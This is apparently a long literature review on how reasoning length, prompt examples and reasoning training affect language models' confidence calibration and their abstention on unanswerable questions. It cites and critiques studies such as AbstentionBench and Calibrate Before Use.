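ECE on a set where every answer is wrong is a poor measure of whether a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model gives 30% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE on the 70 wrong answers alone is 0.30. Only a model that stated 0% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero on them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this case to show that a model with low calibration error can still give many false answers. The change in ECE between effort levels is more informative, because the questions stay the same and accuracy stays at zero.

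Even so, the 7-point rise in confidence on wrong answers doesn't show whether right and wrong answers became harder to tell apart. If confidence rose equally on the questions o3-mini always got right, its ability to rank answers would be roughly unchanged, and a user could compensate by raising the threshold for trusting an answer. If confidence rose less on those questions, it would have become less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC or the change in confidence on right answers, so their results don't show which happened.

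They suggest that extra reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, and they also tried having a fresh copy of the model look for flaws in the reasoning. They point to a similar result in people, who tend to report more confidence after more time to think even when their answers stay the same. The two models differed, which is a reason not to assume the pattern holds for all models. Claude's 2-point rise is small, and two models are too few to show which is typical.

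### Judging how confident experts are

In a second study, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to estimate how confident experts were in a scientific statement. They did not ask the models how sure they were of their own estimates, so the study did not measure whether longer reasoning causes overconfidence, although it is often cited as evidence that it does.

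Their main dataset was 8,094 sentences from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports label many of their findings from low to very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much researchers agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels on 300 test sentences and asked models to choose among four levels for each. They used a second dataset from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances and exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

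Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, chose the right IPCC label 48.7% of the time. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 44.0%, and three college-educated people without climate expertise averaged 36.2%. A small classifier trained on the other sentences scored highest, at 53.7%. These scores suggest that much of the task depends on knowing the evidence and the habits of IPCC authors, knowledge that reasoning does not provide.

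To test the effect of length, the researchers varied the reasoning budget of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate sentences, its accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to a peak of 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points either way, and the early gain amounts to ten sentences. On the cancer classifications, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2% with the largest budget.

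Lacombe and colleagues measured overconfidence by converting the labels to numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and comparing the model's average with the experts'. Flash overestimated the experts' confidence in the climate statements by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens of reasoning. For the cancer data, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Both increases came within the first few hundred tokens, a small part of the range, so they are better evidence about brief reasoning than about very long reasoning.

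The model could score high on this measure with little confidence in its own answers, because it could choose "very high confidence" for a sentence even when that choice was a guess. In the cancer data, overconfidence presumably means placing a substance in a more hazardous group than the experts did, which many people would call caution. The study therefore shows that one model exaggerated the strength of scientific evidence when it reasoned, which matters to anyone who asks a chatbot how settled a scientific question is. It doesn't show whether reasoning distorts the model's confidence in its own answers.

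Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that evidence helps more than reasoning does. But the published reports for this task print each label in brackets at the end of its sentence, so a search that finds the sentence also finds the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looking up the label rather than weighing evidence.

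### Making a model reason past its stopping point

A model may reason at length because it has a lot to work through or because someone prevented it from stopping. Yoon and colleagues examined both cases. When their reasoning models stopped on their own, calibration had improved steadily up to that point, while accuracy had changed little.

The researchers then tried to extend this benefit by adding the word "Wait" when a model had finished reasoning, which made it continue, sometimes for several rounds. On NonambigQA, this did not reliably lower the Brier score. They concluded that the quality of the reasoning mattered more than its quantity. A model that has already considered the plausible alternatives may have nothing useful to add, and the word "Wait" gives it no new facts.

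Longer reasoning may have more room to help on tasks with more than one solution. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports a strong negative correlation between reasoning length and overconfidence on such tasks. The correlation alone doesn't show that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence, but giving models more time to reflect also helped them find more of the solutions and made them less overconfident. This fits the pattern in Mei and colleagues' results, since the extra reasoning was still producing correct answers.

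*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalizes the opposite view. It proposes that a model settles on a hypothesis early and that its later steps mostly support it, so confidence grows while the chance of being right stays fixed. The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trap questions, with prompts that asked for no reasoning, light, medium or heavy reasoning. The results don't support the paper's title. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with the most, which contradicts the assumption that the chance of being right stays fixed. The reported ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. These ECE figures can't be correct, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which the paper gives as 0.245 for heavy reasoning (above 0.25, according to its text). That gap was still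 half the 0.493 measured without reasoning, while mean confidence stayed between 95% and 99%. Only 42% of all responses were usable, and any response that hedged instead of giving a number would have been excluded. The idea that models lock in an early hypothesis remains plausible, but this experiment gives it almost no support.

### What is known about newer models

Few published tests vary the reasoning effort of recent models while keeping the model and questions the same. In the broadest, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at low, medium and high effort where those settings were available.

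The 400 questions asked for statistics about health, personality, jobs and pay. For each, the model gave an estimate and a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. About 95% of the ranges would contain it if the models were well calibrated, but only 9% to 44% did, depending on the model and effort level.

When the researchers pooled the models, more reasoning effort did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. It did widen the ranges relative to the estimates, so the models expressed somewhat more uncertainty, the reverse of what o3-mini did. Greater effort had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% to 37.3% of the true value, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 23%. Hobor and colleagues note that OpenEstimate, an earlier benchmark of numerical estimates, also found that effort made little difference in six leading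 models.

Missing answers could be hiding a benefit of longer reasoning. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable reply to 88.8% of the questions because it used up its 2,000 tokens before answering. At high effort, it answered all of them. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 21.5% at low effort and none at high effort. The questions these models answered at low effort tended to be easier, which makes low effort look better than it was.

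Some of the failures may also come from the questions. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". Unless the rest of the prompt defines "extremely high", a model could understand how the trait varies and still miss the correct figure because it chose a different cutoff. Most of the unusable replies were refusals or requests for clarification, which are reasonable responses to a question like that.

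Correcting the ranges afterwards worked much better than reasoning for longer. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the answers to calculate how much wider a model's ranges needed to be, then widened the remaining ranges by that factor. With a factor of 3, for example, a range of 18% to 22% around an estimate of 20% would become 14% to 26%. After this correction, close to 95% of the ranges contained the true value in most cases.

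*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found a more favourable result for reasoning. It tested GPT-5 with no additional reasoning and with its default setting, which produced about 1,000 tokens per question. Reasoning improved the calibration of both the model's numerical confidence and the hedging phrases in its answers. This experiment compared no reasoning with some, whereas Mei and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues mostly compared some with more. Going from no reasoning to some could bring most of the benefit.

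Public leaderboards seem a natural place to look for more evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, asks models for a confidence with every answer. In April 2025, Scale, one of the organisations behind it, published these results for OpenAI's reasoning models:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Mean confidence, % | Calibration error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 20.3 | 55 | 34 |
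| o4-mini, high effort | 18.1 | 77 | 57 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 13.4 | 96 | 80 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 |

The differences in calibration come mostly from confidence, which varied by 41 points while accuracy varied by 12. But these are different models, and three of the four ran at high effort, so we can't tell from the table how effort affected calibration. The same problem affects the current leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, where calibration errors range from 20 to 89. The top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, while the second has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20.

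The way the organisers chose the questions also raises calibration error. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it or did no better than chance. When accuracy is low, calibration error consists largely of the model's confidence, as with the questions that o3-mini always got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would add to the error, because a confident right answer would count as a confident wrong one. In September 2026, the organisers released a version of the benchmark that they had cleaned up over the previous year.

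Other tests from 2026 also show that high accuracy does not guarantee good calibration, though they don't compare effort levels. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried. A provisional rescoring left fewer wrong answers, so the exact gaps between confidence and accuracy are uncertain. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy of 15 models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

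### When more reasoning should help

The experiments suggest that longer reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence as long as it still corrects answers or finds good reasons for doubt. After that, confidence can keep rising without justification. GPQA and SimpleQA illustrate the two situations, and Yoon and colleagues' results show that doubt alone can improve calibration while accuracy stays nearly flat. The evidence for harm is more limited because it comes largely from o3-mini, and Hobor and colleagues found no similar rise in confidence in newer models.

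No experiment has tested this condition directly. GPQA and SimpleQA differ in subject, format and difficulty as well as in how much reasoning helps. A fairer test would take one model and two groups of questions that it answers equally well without reasoning, one with answers that can be worked out in several steps and one with answers that are isolated facts. The model would answer every question several times at each of five reasoning budgets, from none to the maximum, and state its confidence after each answer.

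Researchers could then separate the questions the model nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong. They should sort the questions using one set of runs and measure confidence in another, so that lucky or unlucky answers don't affect both. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measure, as the budget grows | If reasoning adds evidence | If reasoning only adds conviction |
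|---|---|---|
| Confidence on questions it nearly always gets right | Rises | Rises |
| Confidence on questions it nearly always gets wrong | Falls or stays level | Rises about as much |
| AUROC | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Signed gap on isolated facts | Shrinks or stays level | Grows |

The researchers would have to ask about confidence at the same point throughout. As *CALIBER* (2026) explains, confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right. Comparing confidence before reasoning at a low budget with confidence after reasoning at a high budget would mix the two. The researchers would also need to count every missing or badly formatted reply, since the number of these varied with effort in both Mei and colleagues' and Hobor and colleagues' experiments.

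A further comparison could test whether length itself affects calibration. Researchers would let the model stop on its own for some questions and, for others, make it continue until its reasoning was as long as its longest natural attempts. If calibration improved only when the model stopped on its own, it would be useful to allow longer reasoning but not to force the model to use the full length.

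## Whether examples in the prompt correct or distort confidence

Solved examples help a model use what it already knows by showing it the task and the answer format. For instance, two film reviews labelled "Positive" and "Negative" show that the task is to judge sentiment and that the answer should be one word. The model can also infer from the examples how common each label is and, if they include reasoning, copy its style. The mix of labels and the style of reasoning can change the model's confidence without giving it any information about the new question.

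Worked examples from a different subject can still improve accuracy, especially when their answer format matches that of the problem. Kojima and colleagues put worked commonsense examples before arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose substantially when both were multiple-choice, but much less when the arithmetic problems required a different type of answer.

### How labels and their order shift confidence

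Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured GPT-3's bias toward particular labels. They showed it a negative review, then a positive one, and then the text "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Suppose this bias multiplies the odds of "Positive" by the same factor for every review. The factor is 61.8/38.2, or about 1.62:

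| Probability of "Positive" without the bias | Probability with the bias | Answer and confidence without the bias | Answer and confidence with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | Positive, 80% | Positive, 87% |
| 45% | 57% | Negative, 55% | Positive, 57% |
| 20% | 29% | Negative, 80% | Negative, 71% |

The evidence in the first and last reviews is equally strong, but a user who accepts answers with confidence above 75% would now keep one and reject the other. Whether the model becomes overconfident or underconfident on average depends on how many reviews of each kind it judges.

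The order of the examples can matter even more. With four film reviews in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored between 54.3% and 93.4%, depending only on the order of those reviews. When three positive examples came first and a negative one came last, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews "Negative", although half of them were positive. The same tendency to favour the last example's label might explain why two examples pushed Llama2-13B towards asking for clarification in CLAMBER, but confirming this would require reversing the examples.

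With one biased prompt, the model's probabilities still ranked the reviews well, but the usual cut-off of 50% was too low. Zhao and colleagues found that the model would have been 94% accurate if it had answered "Positive" only when that label's probability exceeded 68%.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by the probability it received when the input was "N/A". In the middle row of the table, this gives 0.57/0.618 for "Positive" and 0.43/0.382 for "Negative", which rescale to 45% and 55%, the original figures. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They call it "calibration", but note that they mean removing a bias, not matching confidence to accuracy.

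### More examples do not steadily improve calibration

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, did measure that match. This is a different team from the one behind CLAMBER. They tested LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta, in sizes from 7 to 30 billion parameters, along with several versions tuned for chat or instructions. Confidence was the probability of the answer token, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model:

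| Task | Accuracy: no examples | Accuracy: one | Accuracy: four | ECE: no examples | ECE: one | ECE: four | ECE: eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| CB (whether one text implies another) | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.814 | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
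| RTE (the same) | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| StrategyQA | 0.450 | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.644 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| World Tree (science) | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.646 | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.206 | – |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.648 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.206 | 0.191 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that miscalibration first rises with the number of examples and then falls, which describes SST-2 well. On five other tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) also rose with the first example but never returned to its starting level, and on AGNews and StrategyQA it fell from the first example. They note that an earlier study by Kadavath and colleagues found that miscalibration fell steadily as examples were added, and that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters may do poorly without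 examples.

The low ECEs without examples are less impressive than they look. On CommonsenseQA, the model was well calibrated because it was unsure and usually wrong. It was right 35.6% of the time, and its average confidence can't have been more than about 40%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE.

A rise in ECE also means different things on different tasks. On SST-2, one example raised accuracy to 93.0% and ECE to 0.163. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the part of ECE that comes from overconfidence, $O$, cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The rest, $U$, comes from underconfidence:

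$$O \le 1 - 0.930 = 0.070, \qquad U = 0.163 - O \ge 0.093$$

One example made the model much better at judging film reviews, but its confidence did not rise to match, so most of the miscalibration was underconfidence.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, adding examples raised confidence more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as consistently overconfident on the four question-answering tasks when the prompt had four examples, so adding ECE to accuracy gives their average confidence. On CommonsenseQA that is about 93%, more than 50 points higher than without examples, while accuracy rose by 29 points.

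One question asked what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed. The right option was "analyse". The smallest model chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.50. The largest model also chose it, with a probability of 0.97, after writing that a blind person cannot hear news.

The researchers blame chain-of-thought for much of this overconfidence, but its effect can't be separated from that of the examples in their main results. Only the examples for the question-answering tasks, not those for the classification tasks, came with written explanations. In the question-answering tasks, the first example therefore added both a demonstration and a line of reasoning. Fu and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of reasoning because they kept the same solved problem and changed only the reasoning.

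A control experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model shows that the variety of examples matters as well as their number. On SST-2, one example gave an accuracy of 74.0% and an ECE of 0.098. Eight different examples gave 95.4% and 0.064, but eight copies of one labelled example gave 82.0% and 0.111. When the prompt repeated a review without repeating its label, accuracy fell to 60.7% and ECE rose to 0.219.

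Correcting the probabilities afterwards reduced calibration error, but how much depended on the method and the prompts used to fit it. With one example on SST-2, LLaMA-2-7B had an ECE of 0.223. Temperature scaling, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, lowered it only to 0.176, even when the researchers tuned it for that prompt. This would be expected if the example had biased the model towards one label, since a common factor can't remove that bias. A more flexible method, which fits a curve and then averages the results within groups, cut ECE to 0.004. When the researchers fitted that method on prompts without examples, ECE was 0.062, so the correction should be rechecked whenever the examples change.

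### What stronger models still take from examples

Newer models can often do a task without being shown an example. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open-weight models on GSM8K and MATH. All prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some added worked examples. The examples usually left the stronger models' accuracy unchanged or lowered it, but they improved accuracy for older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

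Earlier tests overstated the benefit of examples because of how they scored answers. Standard scoring programs for GSM8K took the last number in a reply as the answer, but without examples the models often put the answer inside a box command. Examples led the models to end their replies in a format the program could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, most of the advantage disappeared.

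This kind of mistake can distort calibration results too. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has an ECE of zero. If the scoring program misreads some of its right answers and measures its accuracy as 70%, its ECE will appear to be 0.20. Examples that fix the format would bring the measured ECE back to zero without changing the model's knowledge or confidence.

The stronger models relied little on the content of the examples. Replacing half the words in them with "XXX" had little effect on accuracy in most tests, especially for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Examples can still change which answers deserve doubt, even when the number of wrong answers barely changes. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times.

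### Examples that show a model exploring

In mathematics, the stronger models seemed not to learn even from examples written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy improved little, and Cheng and colleagues report that they did not pick up habits such as self-reflection. Yoon and colleagues found that examples had a much larger effect on how confident models said they were in their answers to factual questions.

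They took three TriviaQA questions from outside their test set, together with the exploratory reasoning that R1-Distill-Qwen had written for them, and placed these in the prompts of three ordinary models:

| Model and prompt | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, baseline | 0.783 | 0.150 | 0.631 | 0.596 | 0.338 | 0.573 |
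| GLM-4, exploratory examples | 0.800 | 0.029 | 0.796 | 0.622 | 0.126 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5, baseline | 0.709 | 0.135 | 0.714 | 0.511 | 0.309 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5, exploratory examples | 0.709 | 0.091 | 0.784 | 0.481 | 0.269 | 0.696 |
| EXAONE-3.5, baseline | 0.728 | 0.118 | 0.712 | 0.519 | 0.326 | 0.670 |
| EXAONE-3.5, exploratory examples | 0.708 | 0.096 | 0.798 | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.759 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose in all six comparisons, while accuracy changed by no more than three points. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's average confidence fell from about 93% to at most 75%.

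The rise in AUROC is the more important result because it means the models became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model could lower its ECE just by copying a more modest tone.

GLM-4 gained the most, partly because its baseline was poor. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. In Yoon and colleagues' main experiment, its ECE on the same dataset was 0.084, so something in the set-up must have differed, but 0.029 is still a large improvement on 0.084. Qwen2.5, the family that Cheng and colleagues studied most closely, gained less.

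Exploratory examples did little for accuracy in either study, but the studies differ on whether a model imitates the reasoning it sees. One possible reason is that recent models have been trained so heavily on mathematics that they follow their own routine instead of the examples, but have no fixed routine for doubting a trivia answer. Nobody has tested this by measuring stated confidence on both kinds of question with the same examples.

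Yoon and colleagues' examples also combined length, hedging phrases such as "maybe", and the weighing of alternatives. The editing experiment suggests that hedging and weighing alternatives both matter, but it edited a reasoning model's own text, not the examples shown to an ordinary model.

### Examples that show doubt or ambiguity

An example can be ambiguous because it fits more than one task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", labelled X or Y. X might stand for an animal or for an outdoor place. CLAMBER's contradiction queries are ambiguous in a similar way.

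Here more examples really should raise confidence, because they rule out one of the two tasks. If the two features vary independently, the chance that $n$ examples still fit both is

$$P(\text{both tasks remain possible}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

which is 50% with two examples and about 6% with five. While both tasks remain possible and give different labels to the next sentence, a well-calibrated model should be 50% confident. Once an example has settled the matter, it should be nearly certain.

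The best OpenAI model of the time worked out the intended task more often than human participants did, but less often than an ideal reasoner would. Tamkin and colleagues then trained an older GPT-3 model on 272 sequences of ambiguous examples. It improved on tasks it had not seen, while training on unambiguous versions brought no improvement. This suggests that a model needs practice with ambiguity to handle it well. However, the experiment changed the model's parameters, and it taught the model to resolve ambiguity by choosing a label, with no option to say that the task was unclear.

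The method in *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also depends on training, despite its name. It calculates an uncertainty score from a model's token probabilities, puts the score in the prompt with the model's first answer, and trains the model to keep, correct or withdraw that answer. On 1,000 science questions, the Vicuna model gave about 846 right answers and 154 wrong ones after ordinary training. With the uncertainty score, it gave about 884 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and declined to answer 56. This shows that a model can learn to use a measure of its own uncertainty, but not that it would do so from a few examples in a prompt.

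*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing prompting alone. Models played a game in which they stated confidence in their answers and got the best expected score by reporting their true probability of being right. A summary of the model's record, including any tendency toward over- or underconfidence, then went into the prompt for new questions. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut average ECE by 58% and raised accuracy, without any training.

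This kind of feedback gives a model information about how often its high-confidence answers were right, which ordinary solved examples do not. But a lower ECE does not show that the model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a prompt without examples to ask three models how likely they were to get a question right. They compared each estimate with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct.

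All three models had much better Brier scores on GSM8K, where they were right 93% to 96% of the time, than on TriviaQA, where they were right 49% to 65% of the time. A model that stated high confidence on every question would produce the same pattern.

At one sampling setting, Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence on TriviaQA had a Brier score of 0.288, slightly worse than the 0.275 expected from random numbers. The researchers used about 7,500 other questions to measure how often answers at each stated confidence were correct, then adjusted the confidence scores to match, which lowered the Brier score to 0.168. Anyone with that many marked answers may do better to use them for this kind of adjustment than as examples in the prompt.

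### What a controlled test would vary

The best evidence that examples can improve discrimination comes from those that show exploratory reasoning. Label mix and order clearly distorted confidence in GPT-3, but how much they still do so in current models is an open question. Examples that contain confidence figures could teach a model when to doubt or merely which number to write. A test that kept these influences apart would use the same model, the same test questions and the same number of examples throughout, and change one feature at a time:

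| Feature | Versions to compare | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and order | Balanced and unbalanced labels, each in several orders | How far confidence follows the frequency or position of a label |
| Variety | Eight different examples, or eight copies of one | Whether the content of extra examples matters |
| Manner of reasoning | One-directional or exploratory reasoning of equal length | Whether exploration helps apart from length |
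| Confidence shown | Always 95%, always 60%, or high for easy questions and low for hard ones | Whether the model copies a number or learns when to doubt |
| Ambiguity shown | All clear, all ambiguous, or half of each | Whether the model spots ambiguity or just asks more often |

The test should include models of different sizes, since *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) found that very small models did better with simple requests for confidence, while large ones benefited from more elaborate prompts. It should also include a prompt that describes the desired behaviour without giving examples. For example, *Clarifying Ambiguities* (Tang, Soulier and Guigue, 2025) builds types of ambiguity into a chain-of-thought prompt for writing clarifying questions. If the prompt without examples works as well as one with them, the examples only make the prompt longer.

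Researchers would need to report accuracy, the signed gap and AUROC for each version, and to check by hand that the scoring program reads every answer format. They should also separately analyse the questions on which the model's answer stays the same, as Fu and colleagues did. The examples would have helped the model if confidence fell mainly on wrong answers, and misled it if confidence rose mainly on them.

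## Whether reasoning helps a model notice an unanswerable question

Some questions have no definite answer. Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Any single figure would be a guess, so a good reply asks for the weight.

In one large test, models trained to reason abstained from answering much less often than ordinary models, but in another, step-by-step prompts made ordinary models abstain more.

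### Six reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It counted a reply as an abstention if the model declined to answer, asked for clarification, or answered with a clear caveat about what was missing. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The datasets also include answerable questions, which showed that few models abstained too readily.

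The questions fall into six groups. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open-weight model:

| Why there is no definite answer | Example | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|
| The answer may have changed since training | The current audience score of a recent television series | 95 |
| The user's intent is unclear | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82 |
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79 |
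| The answer is a matter of opinion | Who the most innovative living inventor is | 73 |
| The context lacks a key detail | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text doesn't mention it | 69 |
| The question assumes something false | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53 |

Larger models were hardly better. Across all datasets, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, the 70-billion version on 64% and the 405-billion version on 68%. Abstention rates varied much more between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions and almost never abstained on medical questions stripped of all information about the patient.

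### Lower abstention in models trained to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by comparing each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was trained from. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which are not a matched pair.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions, % | Abstained on unanswerable questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 78 | 66 |
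| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (ordinary) | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80 | 43 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 75 | 69 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80 | 66 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning training lowers abstention "by 24% on average". This is the average of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points in two models, or 30% and 39% in relative terms. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. o1 and GPT-4o differed by only three points.

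Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training reward causes the drop in abstention. If a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, while pointing out that the question is incomplete earns nothing. Their results give this explanation limited support. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded checkable answers lowered abstention only from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model. R1 Distill, which lost 20 points, was trained to imitate the output of a larger reasoning model. It may have picked up the larger model's tendency to always reach an answer, but nobody has tested this directly.

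A larger reasoning budget generally didn't help models notice unanswerable questions. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of school mathematics problems and fell on another. o1's abstention rate showed no steady trend as reasoning effort increased. On science questions with the context removed, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics questions, its rate varied by no more than three percentage points. The effect of effort on stated confidence also varied between models.

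### Whether the test exaggerates the fall

Kirichenko and colleagues gave the two open reasoning models 4,000 tokens to reason and then forced them to answer. In one published failure, s1.1's reasoning stops mid-sentence and its final answer is a single asterisk, not a confident guess. But the token limit cannot explain the whole drop in abstention. On two sets of math word problems, R1 Distill often finished reasoning within 512 tokens and still abstained much less than Llama 3.3.

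The wording may also have made s1.1 less likely to abstain. After it had reasoned, the researchers inserted "Final Answer:" for it to complete, which encourages a short, definite reply. The ordinary model could write freely and add the caveats that count as abstention.

Another possible source of error is the judge, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that decided whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a sample. It caught 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. Together, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other replies. If a model's true abstention rate is $t$, the judge would therefore report

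$$m = 0.83\,t + 0.09\,(1 - t) = 0.09 + 0.74\,t$$

Errors of this kind make differences between models look smaller, so a true difference of 32 points would appear as 24. The judge could have created the fall only by making different errors on reasoning models. The human check can't rule that out because its sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models.

A newer study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), avoids the tightest of these limits. It compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions, including models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 families. Every model was allowed up to 10,000 tokens and was warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the ordinary models.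 The difference between the two gaps was large and statistically clear. However, reasoning training also improves answers, so part of the difference could come from better answering rather than worse abstention.

### Doubt in the reasoning that never reaches the answer

One multiple-choice question in *AbstentionBench* asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had deleted the length of the ladder and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, the model s1.1 noted several times that the length was missing. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the options, and answered 6√2 metres per second without indicating that any information was missing.

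When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions. It also found more on answerable ones, particularly for s1.1, whose developers designed it to question its own work. Treating every written doubt as an abstention would therefore block some good answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined this gap in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used competition mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. They instructed the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

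Many of the failures were not confident wrong answers. Liu and colleagues separated replies that invented the missing detail from those that reached no conclusion within 10,000 tokens:

| Model | Abstained, % | Invented an answer, % | Reached no conclusion, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 |

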